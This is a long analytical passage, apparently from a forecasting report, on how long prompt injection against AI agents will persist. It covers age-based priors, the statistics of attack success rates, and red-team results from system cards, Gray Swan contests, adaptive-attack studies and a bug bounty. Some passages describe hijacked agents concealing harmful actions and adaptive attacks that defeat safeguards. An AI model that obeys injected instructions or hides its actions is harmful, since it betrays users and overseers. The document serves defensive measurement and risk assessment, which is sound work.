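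From 12 September 2022 to early December 2026 is 4.23 years. This gives prompt injection an 81% chance of lasting at least one more year, 68% for two, 46% for five and 30% for ten. The median is another 4.23 years, with a 95% interval from about six weeks to 165 years.

The result depends heavily on the start date. One could date the problem from 2013, as a late form of adversarial examples, which raises the chance that it will last ten more years from 30% to 57%. One could also argue that the relevant problem began with the release of browser agents such as Atlas in October 2025, which lowers the chance to 10%. The rule gives no reason to prefer any of these dates.

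The present is also not a random moment in a problem's life, because people make forecasts when a problem is prominent, which may be early, before most of the research on it. The rule ignores how much effort goes into a solution, so it gives the same estimate for a problem that thousands of researchers are working on and one that everyone has abandoned. It also ignores the threshold, although an agent should reach 1 in 1,000 sooner than 1 in 10,000.

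The rule would have done badly on the three old flaws. When each had been public for 4.23 years, the rule would have given it a 30% chance of lasting ten more, and all three did. If the rule were right and the cases were independent, this would happen only 3% of the time. But these flaws are in the sample because they lasted, so the result is weaker evidence against the rule than it looks.

Finally, the rule assumes that the problem still exists. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the model resisted attacks in all 129 browser scenarios of a test, so the problem may no longer exist for that model. But 129 scenarios are too few to show that an agent meets a limit of 1 in 1,000, and the calculation here assumes that no agent had met the limits for tiers 2 and 3 by December 2026.

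### A prior for each tier

The prior below combines four estimates of the chance that agents will meet a tier's limits within two, five and ten years of December 2026. It leaves out current test results so that a forecaster can add them later without counting them twice. Tier 1 is outside the forecast, so it has no prior.

The row for old software flaws uses the rate of 1/93 per year. The rows for adversarial examples and for prompt injection's own age use the n/(n + m) rule, with n equal to 13 and 4.23 years respectively. The figures for managed problems are a judgement, because nobody has dated when payment fraud or phishing became tolerable. They assume that vendors can deliver updates quickly and that spending limits can give agents much of the protection they give bank customers.

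| Source of the estimate | Within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Weight for tier 2 | Weight for tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old software flaws | 2% | 5% | 10% | 25% | 45% |
| Managed problems | 20% | 50% | 75% | 40% | 10% |
| Adversarial examples | 13% | 28% | 43% | 15% | 25% |
| Age of prompt injection | 32% | 54% | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| **Prior for tier 2** | **17%** | **36%** | **53%** | | |
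| **Prior for tier 3** | **13%** | **25%** | **37%** | | |

Each prior is a weighted average. The prior for tier 2 within ten years is 0.25 × 10% + 0.40 × 75% + 0.15 × 43% + 0.20 × 70%, or 53%.

The weights are also a judgement. Managed problems get the most weight in tier 2 because a loss of up to $10,000 is the sort that banks and insurers already cover. They get little weight in tier 3 because a refund can't restore the confidentiality of many people's records, and an administrator's account has nothing like a spending limit. Tier 3 therefore gives more weight to cases in which the flaw itself had to become rare. The age rule gets the same modest weight in both tiers because it doesn't account for how strict a limit is.

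The ten-year estimate depends most on the weight given to managed problems. A forecaster who agrees with David C that prompt injection will follow the course of SQL injection, with a decade of breaches before designs improve, might move 20 points of tier 2's weight from managed problems to old software flaws. The estimate would then fall from 53% to 40%. Changing the age rule's start date from 2022 to 2013 instead would lower it only to 48%.

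The remaining probability, 47% for tier 2 and 63% for tier 3, covers agents meeting the limits after December 2036 or never meeting them. We can't use past cases to separate these two outcomes, because a flaw that will decline in its sixtieth year looks the same until then as one that will never decline.

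## What an attack success rate does and does not show

The prior does not account for how well today's agents resist attacks. Most of the evidence on this comes from attack success rates, which estimate q, the chance that an attack hijacks an agent that encounters it. These rates are easy to misread. In one large contest, the same model's rate was 0.5% when counted by attempt and 35% when counted by scenario.

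### How testers build a red-team test

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes that contest, in which 464 people attacked 13 models on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

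In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if a program found that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's reply concealed it. About 16% of attempts made Gemini 2.5 Pro take the harmful action, but the reply concealed it in only about half of those cases, so the published rate is 8.5%. The 16% figure is closer to the q in the invoice example, because a company loses the money whether or not the hijacked agent's reply mentions the payment.

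The rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging, so the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Against Claude Opus 4.5, only 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeded, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). The 35% matters more for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it would have been lower with fewer attempts.

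Finally, testers choose which safeguards to leave on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a test with 129 simulated browser environments and ten attempts in each. 3.70% of attempts succeeded with safeguards off and extended reasoning on, and none succeeded with the company's strongest safeguards on. The first rate is useful for comparing models, but customers aren't exposed to it, because the tested product always has some safeguards on when they use it.

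### Success over several attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, an attacker fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

ASR at k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark can be used to check this formula. Gray Swan built it with several AI developers and two government institutes, from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models. Anthropic reports that a single attempt succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time. The formula predicts that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 38% of the time, but the measured figure was 20.0%. The 3.1% figure is close to the 3.77% that OpenAI found in its own tests of indirect attacks, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

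The gap between predicted and measured rates can be much wider over more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, in which single attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100, but the measured figures were 33.6% and 63%.

The formula fails because scenarios are not equally difficult. Suppose attacks work 31% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the other nine. The average is still 3.1%, but 15 attempts per scenario will almost certainly break the weak one and none of the others, so the ASR after 15 attempts is about 10%. Successful attacks were also clustered in Anthropic's browser test. With safeguards off, if each attempt had independently had a 3.70% chance of success, the attacks would have broken about 40 of the 129 scenarios,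 but they broke 11.

Attacks differ in strength too. If an attacker picks each one at random from a large pool, only their average strength matters. But an attacker who tries 15 versions of one weak idea will probably fail every time, which also brings the measured figure below the prediction.

### The beta-binomial model

A better formula lets p vary between scenarios. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set the shape of the curve, and the average p is α/(α + β). For a given p, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, so the combined model is called beta-binomial.

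Each failure is evidence that the scenario is a hard one. After i failures, the chance that the next attempt also fails is (β + i)/(α + β + i), which rises towards 1. Multiplying these chances for k attempts gives

ASR at k = 1 − β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

For GPT-5.6 Sol, an α of 0.146 and a β of 4.56 reproduce both measurements. With these values, the first attempt succeeds 3.1% of the time, but a fifteenth attempt after 14 failures succeeds only 0.8% of the time.

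A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit almost any two measurements, so this agreement is not evidence for the model. A simpler model, in which attacks succeed 14% of the time in 22% of scenarios and never in the rest, fits just as well. The table shows how far the models diverge at 100 attempts. No one has published a measurement for Sol at that number of attempts.

| Assumption about scenarios | ASR at 1 | ASR at 15 | ASR at 100 |
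|---|---|---|---|
| All equally difficult | 3.1% | 37.6% | 95.7% |
| Difficulty follows a beta distribution | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| 22% are breakable, the rest are not | 3.1% | 20.0% | 22.4% |

Jailbreak researchers have the same problem. Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000, and their predictions were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simple baseline. But *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a beta distribution could not fit its data, because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many never did in 100. It solved this by adding a separate group of requests with a success rate of zero. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses a log-normal distribution instead. Forecasters should therefore be wary of any ASR at 1,000 attempts that testers extrapolated from a few dozen.

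Rankings can also change with the number of attempts. Feng and colleagues compared two jailbreaking methods on the same model, and the one that did worse with a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. Likewise, a product that looks safer in a single-attempt test may be less safe against an attacker who keeps trying.

### What zero successes prove

A test with no successes can still rule out high success rates. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tested 56 attack templates, handwritten from descriptions in earlier research, on simulated websites including a bank, a shop and a personnel portal. Most of the 793 test runs used older models. On the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, none of 140 attacks on multi-step tasks succeeded, and Saban gives a 95% upper bound of 2.60% on the true success rate.

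To derive this bound, suppose the true rate is p. The chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. A standard 95% interval leaves 2.5% on each side, so the upper bound is the p at which a clean result would occur only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.025, so p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

With n = 140, the upper bound p is 2.60%. The 140 runs exclude 18 that lacked a valid target. Two of those 18 were apparent successes on a banking task whose correct answer had changed during the experiment. Counting all 158 runs would raise the upper bound to 4.5%.

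The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers because no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The same formula gives an upper bound of 2.8% on the attack success rate. An agent with a true rate of 1%, ten times the tier 2 limit for a targeted user, would pass such a test 27% of the time.

The table shows how many trials would be enough to bring the upper bound down to a given limit. A limit of one in 100,000 is stricter than tier 3 and corresponds to the strict end of level 4 in IEC 61508.

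| Limit | Trials needed with no success | Trials needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (tier 2) | 3,700 | 5,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 (tier 3) | 36,900 | 55,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 368,900 | 557,200 |

The strictest limit would take more trials on a single agent than the Gray Swan contest collected on 13 models, which was about 272,000.

### Why repeated attempts are not independent trials

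Testers cannot reliably reach these numbers by repeating attempts on existing scenarios. The 1,290 attempts in Anthropic's browser test would give an upper bound of 0.29% on the attack success rate if they were independent, but ten attempts on one scenario share the same page, task and goal, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

Another of Anthropic's tests shows how misleading this can be. An automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios in which the agent controlled a computer through its screen. Against Opus 5 with extended reasoning, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario. If the testers had left that scenario out, they would have seen no successes in 2,600 attempts, and the formula would have given an upper bound of 0.14%, about a quarter of the 0.54% they measured.

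A forecaster can estimate how much information repeated attempts provide. If any two attempts on the same scenario have correlation ρ, making ten attempts per scenario multiplies the variance of the measured success rate by 1 + 9ρ, compared with independent attempts. In the beta-binomial model, ρ is 1/(α + β + 1). Fitting the model to the browser results without safeguards gives a ρ of about 0.6, so the variance is 6.4 times larger and the 1,290 attempts provide about as much information as 200 independent ones. If the correlation is the same with safeguards on, which nobody has measured, the upper bound on the full product's attack success rate is about 1.8%.

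Treating each scenario as one trial is simpler and more cautious. It also fits q, which covers a whole task. The 2.8% bound then applies to an attacker with ten attempts, and an attacker with 100 could succeed more often.

All of these bounds also assume that future attacks resemble those in the test. They account for chance in which scenarios and attacks the testers sampled, but not for new attack techniques.

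### Replayed and adaptive attacks

Attacks tailored to a defence can succeed far more often than the attacks used in its original evaluation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers tailored an attack to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and other methods, and raised the rate above 90% for most of them. For one model trained to resist injections, the rate was 2% against a standard set of fixed attacks and 96% against an automated search tailored to it.

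More than 500 people joined a contest to break some of the same defences. On the subset of cases where the researchers could compare them with the automated search, the participants collectively succeeded in every case and the search in 69%. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. The result is less alarming for current products than it sounds, because many of the defences were academic prototypes and the researchers assumed an attacker with ample computing power. But it shows that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is almost no evidence that a defence will stop new ones.

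Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), from Perplexity and Purdue University, repeated the comparison with newer models in *BrowseSafe++*. They collected injections, mostly from live websites that a deployed browser agent had visited, and rebuilt the surrounding pages to remove private information. They then tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. An attacking system first tried the original injection. If that failed, one model examined what the agent had done and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. The researchers reset the simulated environment before each attempt, and a program checked whether the attack had met its goal.

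The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and the adapted ones on 30.66% to 95.41%. Some attacks only had to change the agent's answer to the user, while others had to change something in the environment, such as a file or a message.

| Agent | Replayed | Adapted, state-changing | Adapted, answer only | Adapted, all goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 7.90% | 40.57% | 30.66% |
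| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 28.52% | 81.43% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 59.45% | 86.00% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 83.51% | 96.86% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 82.13% | 98.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 90.03% | 96.86% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 91.41% | 97.00% | 95.41% |

The state-changing column is the most relevant to payments and account administration, where the harm comes from what the agent does. The overall rates overstate the risk for these tasks because answer-only attacks succeeded more often and, judging from the rates, made up roughly 70% of the total. But even the best result in the state-changing column, 7.90%, is 79 times the tier 2 limit. Safeguards outside the model would have to stop almost 99% of those hijackings to meet the limit.

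The jump in success from replayed to adapted attacks combines the effects of revision and repetition, since the adaptive attacker revised its text and had up to 64 attempts instead of one. The independence formula gives the highest success rate that repetition alone could achieve at a given average rate per attempt. For GPT-5.5, 64 attempts at 0.49% each would succeed at most 27% of the time, so revision must account for much of the adaptive attacker's 65.23% success rate. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, which is more than the adaptive attacker achieved, so the result doesn't show that revision helped. Huang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *ANGLER* by giving both attackers the same number of runs, and adaptation added only about five percentage points.

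These results also make Saban's clean record less reassuring. Saban's attacks were hand-written, and the strongest automated attacker in the study had only five attempts per combination of task and attack. That attacker also failed, in 100 runs that cost about $10. Chen and colleagues' attacker had a larger budget and was far more successful, even against newer models from the same two companies.

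A model can obey injections that it is able to detect, so a good detection score does not show that its attack success rate is low. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages as attacked or clean, and separately to carry out tasks on the attacked pages. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed an injection, it had classified that page as attacked.

### How test attackers differ from real ones

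Anthropic argues that adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, who optimises against the test scenarios themselves and gets many attempts at each. Real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be caught. Dziemian and colleagues make a similar point about their contest, where participants could see the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. They describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

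The argument is convincing for ordinary users who come across an injection on a public page. The attacker can't see their screens, and the injections that Chen and colleagues collected from real websites rarely worked as written. The argument is weaker for a company treasurer specifically targeted by criminals. The criminals can subscribe to the same product and practice on an imitation of the treasurer's task, although they have to guess what else the agent will read.

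Attackers may not need the product they are targeting to develop an attack. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models. Those that had worked against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. Attacks on weak models seldom worked on strong ones, so an attacker gains most by practising on a robust model.

The contest rates are also a weaker upper bound than they seem. Participants had a single turn, whereas a real attacker could spread a deception over several pages or emails. The rates count only attacks that met the concealment requirement. The contest's main rounds lasted two weeks, and successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

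### Robustness in browsers and in coding agents

A rate measured in a browser may not hold when the same model does other work. Saban took the two models that had resisted all 140 browser attacks and tested them as coding agents, hiding the attack in a skill file, a document of instructions that the agent loads at the start of a session. The attacks were again hand-written. The most effective one succeeded in all 40 runs against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 79 of 100 against GPT-5.4. Across all the methods tried on each model, the average success rate was 33.3% against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% against GPT-5.4.

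Saban's explanation is that developers have trained their models heavily against browser attacks, which researchers have studied for longer, and much less against malicious skill files. Another plausible reason is that an agent is supposed to follow a skill file but has no reason to take orders from a web page. This gives the coding attacks an advantage that more training may not remove. The comparison therefore shows that robustness depends on the setting, but not that training against browser attacks fails to protect against other kinds.

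Dziemian and colleagues also found differences between settings, even though all their attacks arrived in content that the agent had no reason to obey. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through screenshots and 8.9% of the time when it called tools directly, whereas most models were most vulnerable when calling tools. A browser result is therefore a poor guide to the security of an agent that also opens code repositories or loads instructions written by others. Such an agent needs a separate test of each route by which an attacker's text could reach it.

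## Red-team and field results from August 2025 to November 2026

Anthropic has published the longest series of test results for browser agents, but the results cannot be read as a trend. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time in August 2025, 8.0% in November, 31.5% in May 2026 and 0.93% in June. Anthropic replaced the test between November and May, so the increase is not evidence that agents became easier to hijack. The later results also reflect large differences between models.

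### Anthropic's browser tests

The table lists Anthropic's results by publication date. Results from June 2026 onward come from system cards, the reports the company publishes with new models, and are all for models with extended thinking on. A scenario counts as broken if at least one attempt succeeded.

| Published | Model or product | Test | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, safeguards on |
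|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | 123 test cases | 23.6% | Not given | 11.2% | Not given |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% | Not given | 1.4% | Not given |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 129 environments, 10 attempts each | 50.7% | 98 | 1.16% | 7 |
| June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Same 129 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% | 1 |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Same 129 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% | 0 |
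| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Same 129 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% | 0 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Same 129 | 3.70% | 11 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5 | 110 environments, 10 attempts each | 6.04% | 18 | 0.09% | 1 |
| September 2026 | Opus 5 | Same 110 | 2.09% | 7 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Same 110 | 0.28% | 2 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Same 110 | 2.64% | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Much of the early improvement came from safeguards. In November 2025, Anthropic found that its older safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. The improved safeguards also lowered the rate for the less robust Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%. In the 129-environment test, attacks hijacked Sonnet 4.6 in half of attempts without safeguards and in about 1% with them.

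The models themselves improved too. In Anthropic's June results, attackers broke 76% of the 129 scenarios against Sonnet 4.6, 63% against Opus 4.8, and 7% against Sonnet 5. This is the table's best evidence that the models have become harder to hijack, because the test was the same for all three. The zeros in the last two columns are less informative, because zero successes in 110 scenarios are compatible with a true success rate of up to 3.3%.

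Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's system card for the model reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. The warning may concern text that users paste into their own messages, which Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists as one area where the model behaves differently from Opus 5. If so, it matters most to people who copy part of a hostile page into a request, because the agent then has some reason to treat that text as the user's own words.

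The table leaves out Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 and Gemini 4. A forecaster should add results for these models before treating the last rows as current.

### How a new test changes the rate

Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 were run on both the 129-environment test and the 110-environment test that replaced it. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 8.5% of scenarios on the old test in July and 6.4% on the new one in September. Against Sonnet 5, their success rate fell from 7.0% to 1.8%. The models had not changed, so the new test was probably easier for them, although chance may explain part of the difference.

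On the September test, Fable 5.1 scored 2.64% and Opus 5 scored 2.09%, so Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than the older model. Comparing Fable 5.1's September score with Opus 5's 3.70% in July would wrongly suggest progress.

The September test also replayed attacks that testers had developed against an earlier model, Opus 4.7, on the other models. That makes it a static test for the newer models, whereas Anthropic had described the 129-environment version as adaptive. September's zeros are therefore weaker evidence than July's, even though the attacks still worked on every model without safeguards.

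A new test can also make a model look worse. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of hijacking Opus 5 on Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection benchmark. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and hundreds of attacks, and the chance of hijacking the same model was 4.8%.

Anthropic has also dropped Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark that Gray Swan developed with the UK AI Security Institute. ART measures the chance of a successful attack within 1, 10 and 100 attempts in 19 scenarios. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of results for Claude Mythos Preview, a single attempt succeeded against that model 0.1% of the time, and attackers almost never succeeded even with 100 attempts. The benchmark had become too easy, because scores this close to zero can't show whether the next model is any better. Without ART, no Gray Swan benchmark covers the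 whole period.

### How a stronger attacker changes the rate

The largest jump in any of these results came from improving the attacker. Gray Swan's Shade is an automated system that learns to write injections through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. For the September system card, Gray Swan ran two versions of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios, with the newer version trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

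| Model, with extended thinking | Older Shade, no injection screening | Newer Shade, no injection screening | Newer Shade, injection screening on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |

These are rates per attempt. With 200 attempts per scenario, the newer attacker succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5, even with the screening on.

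Anthropic calls this a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well, because Shade trained on the scenarios it was attacking. But the older version of Shade had also trained on them, so that training doesn't explain the increase. A forecaster who had seen only the older version's 0.3% success rate against Sonnet 5 would have underestimated the newer version's rate by a factor of 65.

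The September browser test did not include this kind of attacker. Coding agents read different material from browser agents, and the full auto mode that protected the browser agents does more than the screening in this table. Still, we don't know whether the browser results would still be zero against an attacker that had trained on the browser scenarios for as long.

### Differences between models

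A more capable model can be easier to hijack. Attackers succeeded in 71 of the 129 browser scenarios against Mythos 5, but in only nine against the less capable Sonnet 5. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported that the model had the best result so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark, so a buyer who relied on that benchmark would have had no warning of the browser result.

Some of these differences may be due to which model the attackers practised on. The September attacks came from tests against Opus 4.7, so they may work best on models that share its weaknesses. Similarly, Anthropic expected a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6 in the coding tests because the attacker had trained against that model.

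Extended thinking raised the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser but lowered it from 17.44% to 7.03% in coding. Gray Swan later found that some of its runs labelled "without thinking" had used thinking. In tests where the agent operates a computer through its screen, the correction raised Anthropic's reported rate for Opus 5 without thinking from 0.39% to 3.57%.

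The September results also show a problem that earlier tests could not have detected. Anthropic's newest models have classifiers that screen for dangerous requests about hacking or biology. When a classifier blocks a request, an older model may answer instead. This protects against misuse, but the older model may be easier to hijack.

In the browser test of Fable 5.1, 21 of the 29 successful attacks came after such a switch, 20 of them against Opus 4.8. About 11% of attempts, or roughly 120, switched to Opus 4.8, and about 17% of those succeeded, compared with about 0.9% when Fable 5.1 handled the whole session. Fable 5's one failure with auto mode on also followed a switch to Opus 4.8. For a forecaster, the relevant q is that of the whole product, including every model it may switch to. The problem looks fixable, since a company can replace the older model with a more robust one, and Anthropic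 is working on how its classifiers interact.

### A longer series from computer-use tests

Browser results from before the spring of 2026 are hard to compare with later ones. Anthropic's computer-use tests seem to offer a more consistent series, and the agent in them works from the screen, as some web agents do.

VentureBeat reports that a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time in February 2026. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests had 14 scenarios, so both sets of tests probably used the same scenarios.

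| Published | Model, with extended thinking | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken of 14, no safeguards | Scenarios broken of 14, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 11 | 8 |
| June 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 7 | 8 |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 4 | 3 |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 4 | 4 |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 1 | 1 |
| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | 0.07% | 2 | 2 |

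The rate per attempt fell by a factor of about 250 in seven months. This improvement is more convincing than the browser series because the attacker trained directly against the test scenarios. But there are only 14 scenarios, and they become a worse guide to new attacks each time a company tests another model on them.

The safeguards also helped much less here than in the browser. Attackers succeeded in as many scenarios against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 with the safeguards on as with them off. A safeguard that stops nearly all attacks in a browser test may therefore do little for an agent that works in other programs.

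### The Gray Swan competition and benchmark

Gray Swan's competition and the benchmark that grew out of it are the best source for comparisons between companies. In the competition, which had a $40,000 prize pool, Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks succeeded most often in tool use, at 4.82% of attempts, compared with 3.13% in computer use and 2.51% in coding.

One participant wrote an attack template that worked, with small changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine of the 13 models. This makes it more plausible that a single attack could cause clustered losses, and suggests that those losses could affect customers of several companies at once.

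The competition also gives little reason to expect smarter models to be secure without further effort. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science exam and the success rate of attacks on it was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the exam, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

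The attacks in the benchmark are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data, destroying files or making payments the user did not intend. The September version had 1,804 attacks, up from 1,130 in July. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

| Model | Developer | July, 28 scenarios | September, 37 scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | Not tested | 1.0% |
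| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% | Not given |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% | Not given |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% | Not given |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | Not given | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google | Not given | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% | Not given |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% | Not given |
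| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% | Not given |

In September, most models from other developers had rates between 24% and 53%.

Anthropic published this ranking and comes first in it, which is a reason for caution. But Claude models also had the lowest rates in the competition, whose authors include staff from OpenAI and Meta, and Sonnet 5 was the hardest model to hijack in the *BrowseSafe++* tests by Perplexity and Purdue University. Anthropic's lead may be larger than it looks, because the Claude models ran without their injection safeguards, while other companies' models ran in their public versions, possibly with safeguards on.

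A different bias may favour the companies that took part. Gray Swan shares the competition's successful attacks with the developers of the models that were successfully attacked. Developers can use those attacks to train their next model. That model may do better on similar attacks than on new ones. Gray Swan limits another source of unfairness by selecting attacks that work on several models, and the September results leave out models that participants had targeted directly.

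The benchmark covers coding, tool use and computer use, but has no separate category for browsing. Fable 5.1's overall 1.0% combines 0.0% in tool use, 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in computer use. The computer-use figure is the most relevant for someone choosing a web agent, and it is also the worst of the three.

### What OpenAI, Google and Meta publish

In June 2026, VentureBeat compared what four companies had published about prompt injection. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and showed how attackers' success rate grew with repeated attempts in three of these. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the model to outside services such as email. Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Meta had no system card for a closed model, but offered open models, security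 tools and results on AgentDojo, a public set of 97 agent tasks.

Without published numbers, a forecaster can't tell whether a product is improving and has to rely on outside tests. A company may test thoroughly without publishing anything, and detailed reports of failures may just reflect greater openness.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, OpenAI's most capable GPT-5.6 model scored 20.0%, against 20.8% for GPT-5.5, so one new generation of models brought almost no measurable progress. OpenAI also reports 3.77% for GPT-5.6, but that figure is for different attacks, and nobody has published an earlier score on them to show a trend.

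Google's models have improved more. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model because some of the attacks came from participants who had been targeting it. Gemini 3.7 Flash later had the best September result of any non-Anthropic model.

These results suggest that different companies' agents will become secure enough at different times, perhaps a year or more apart. In November 2025, The Decoder reported attack success rates of up to 92% against rivals of Opus 4.5. Against Opus 4.5 itself, 63% of attackers succeeded when given 100 attempts. The first agent to meet a given limit on attack success may therefore arrive well before a typical agent does.

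### A live bug bounty

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders to find flaws. For the Sonnet 5 system card, Gray Swan ran a week-long bounty in which expert attackers competed to hijack several models without knowing which was which. They could submit only one successful attack per scenario and model, so nobody could raise a model's attack success rate by repeating an attack that worked. The 11 scenarios covered tool use, coding and computer use.

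| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.19% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.19% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% |
| Least robust model | 14.29% |

This comparison is fairer than most because the models' names were hidden, so attackers could not concentrate on one they expected to be weak. The attackers also wrote new attacks for these models, rather than replaying old ones as some benchmarks do. The Claude models again ran without the protections in Anthropic's products. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did not take part because Anthropic had withdrawn them under a US export-control directive.

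Opus 4.8 tied for first place in the bounty with a rate of 0.19%, but its rate in Anthropic's browser test was 31.5%, more than 160 times as high. Both figures can be right because the tests differ. The bounty counted every attempt, including early guesses, and had no browser scenarios. The browser test used strong attacks by professionals in environments where the agent was certain to see them. Neither rate is the q for a real task, since the bounty rate is too low for a skilled attacker who has already found an attack that works, and the browser rate is too high for an ordinary user with safeguards on.

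### Outside demonstrations

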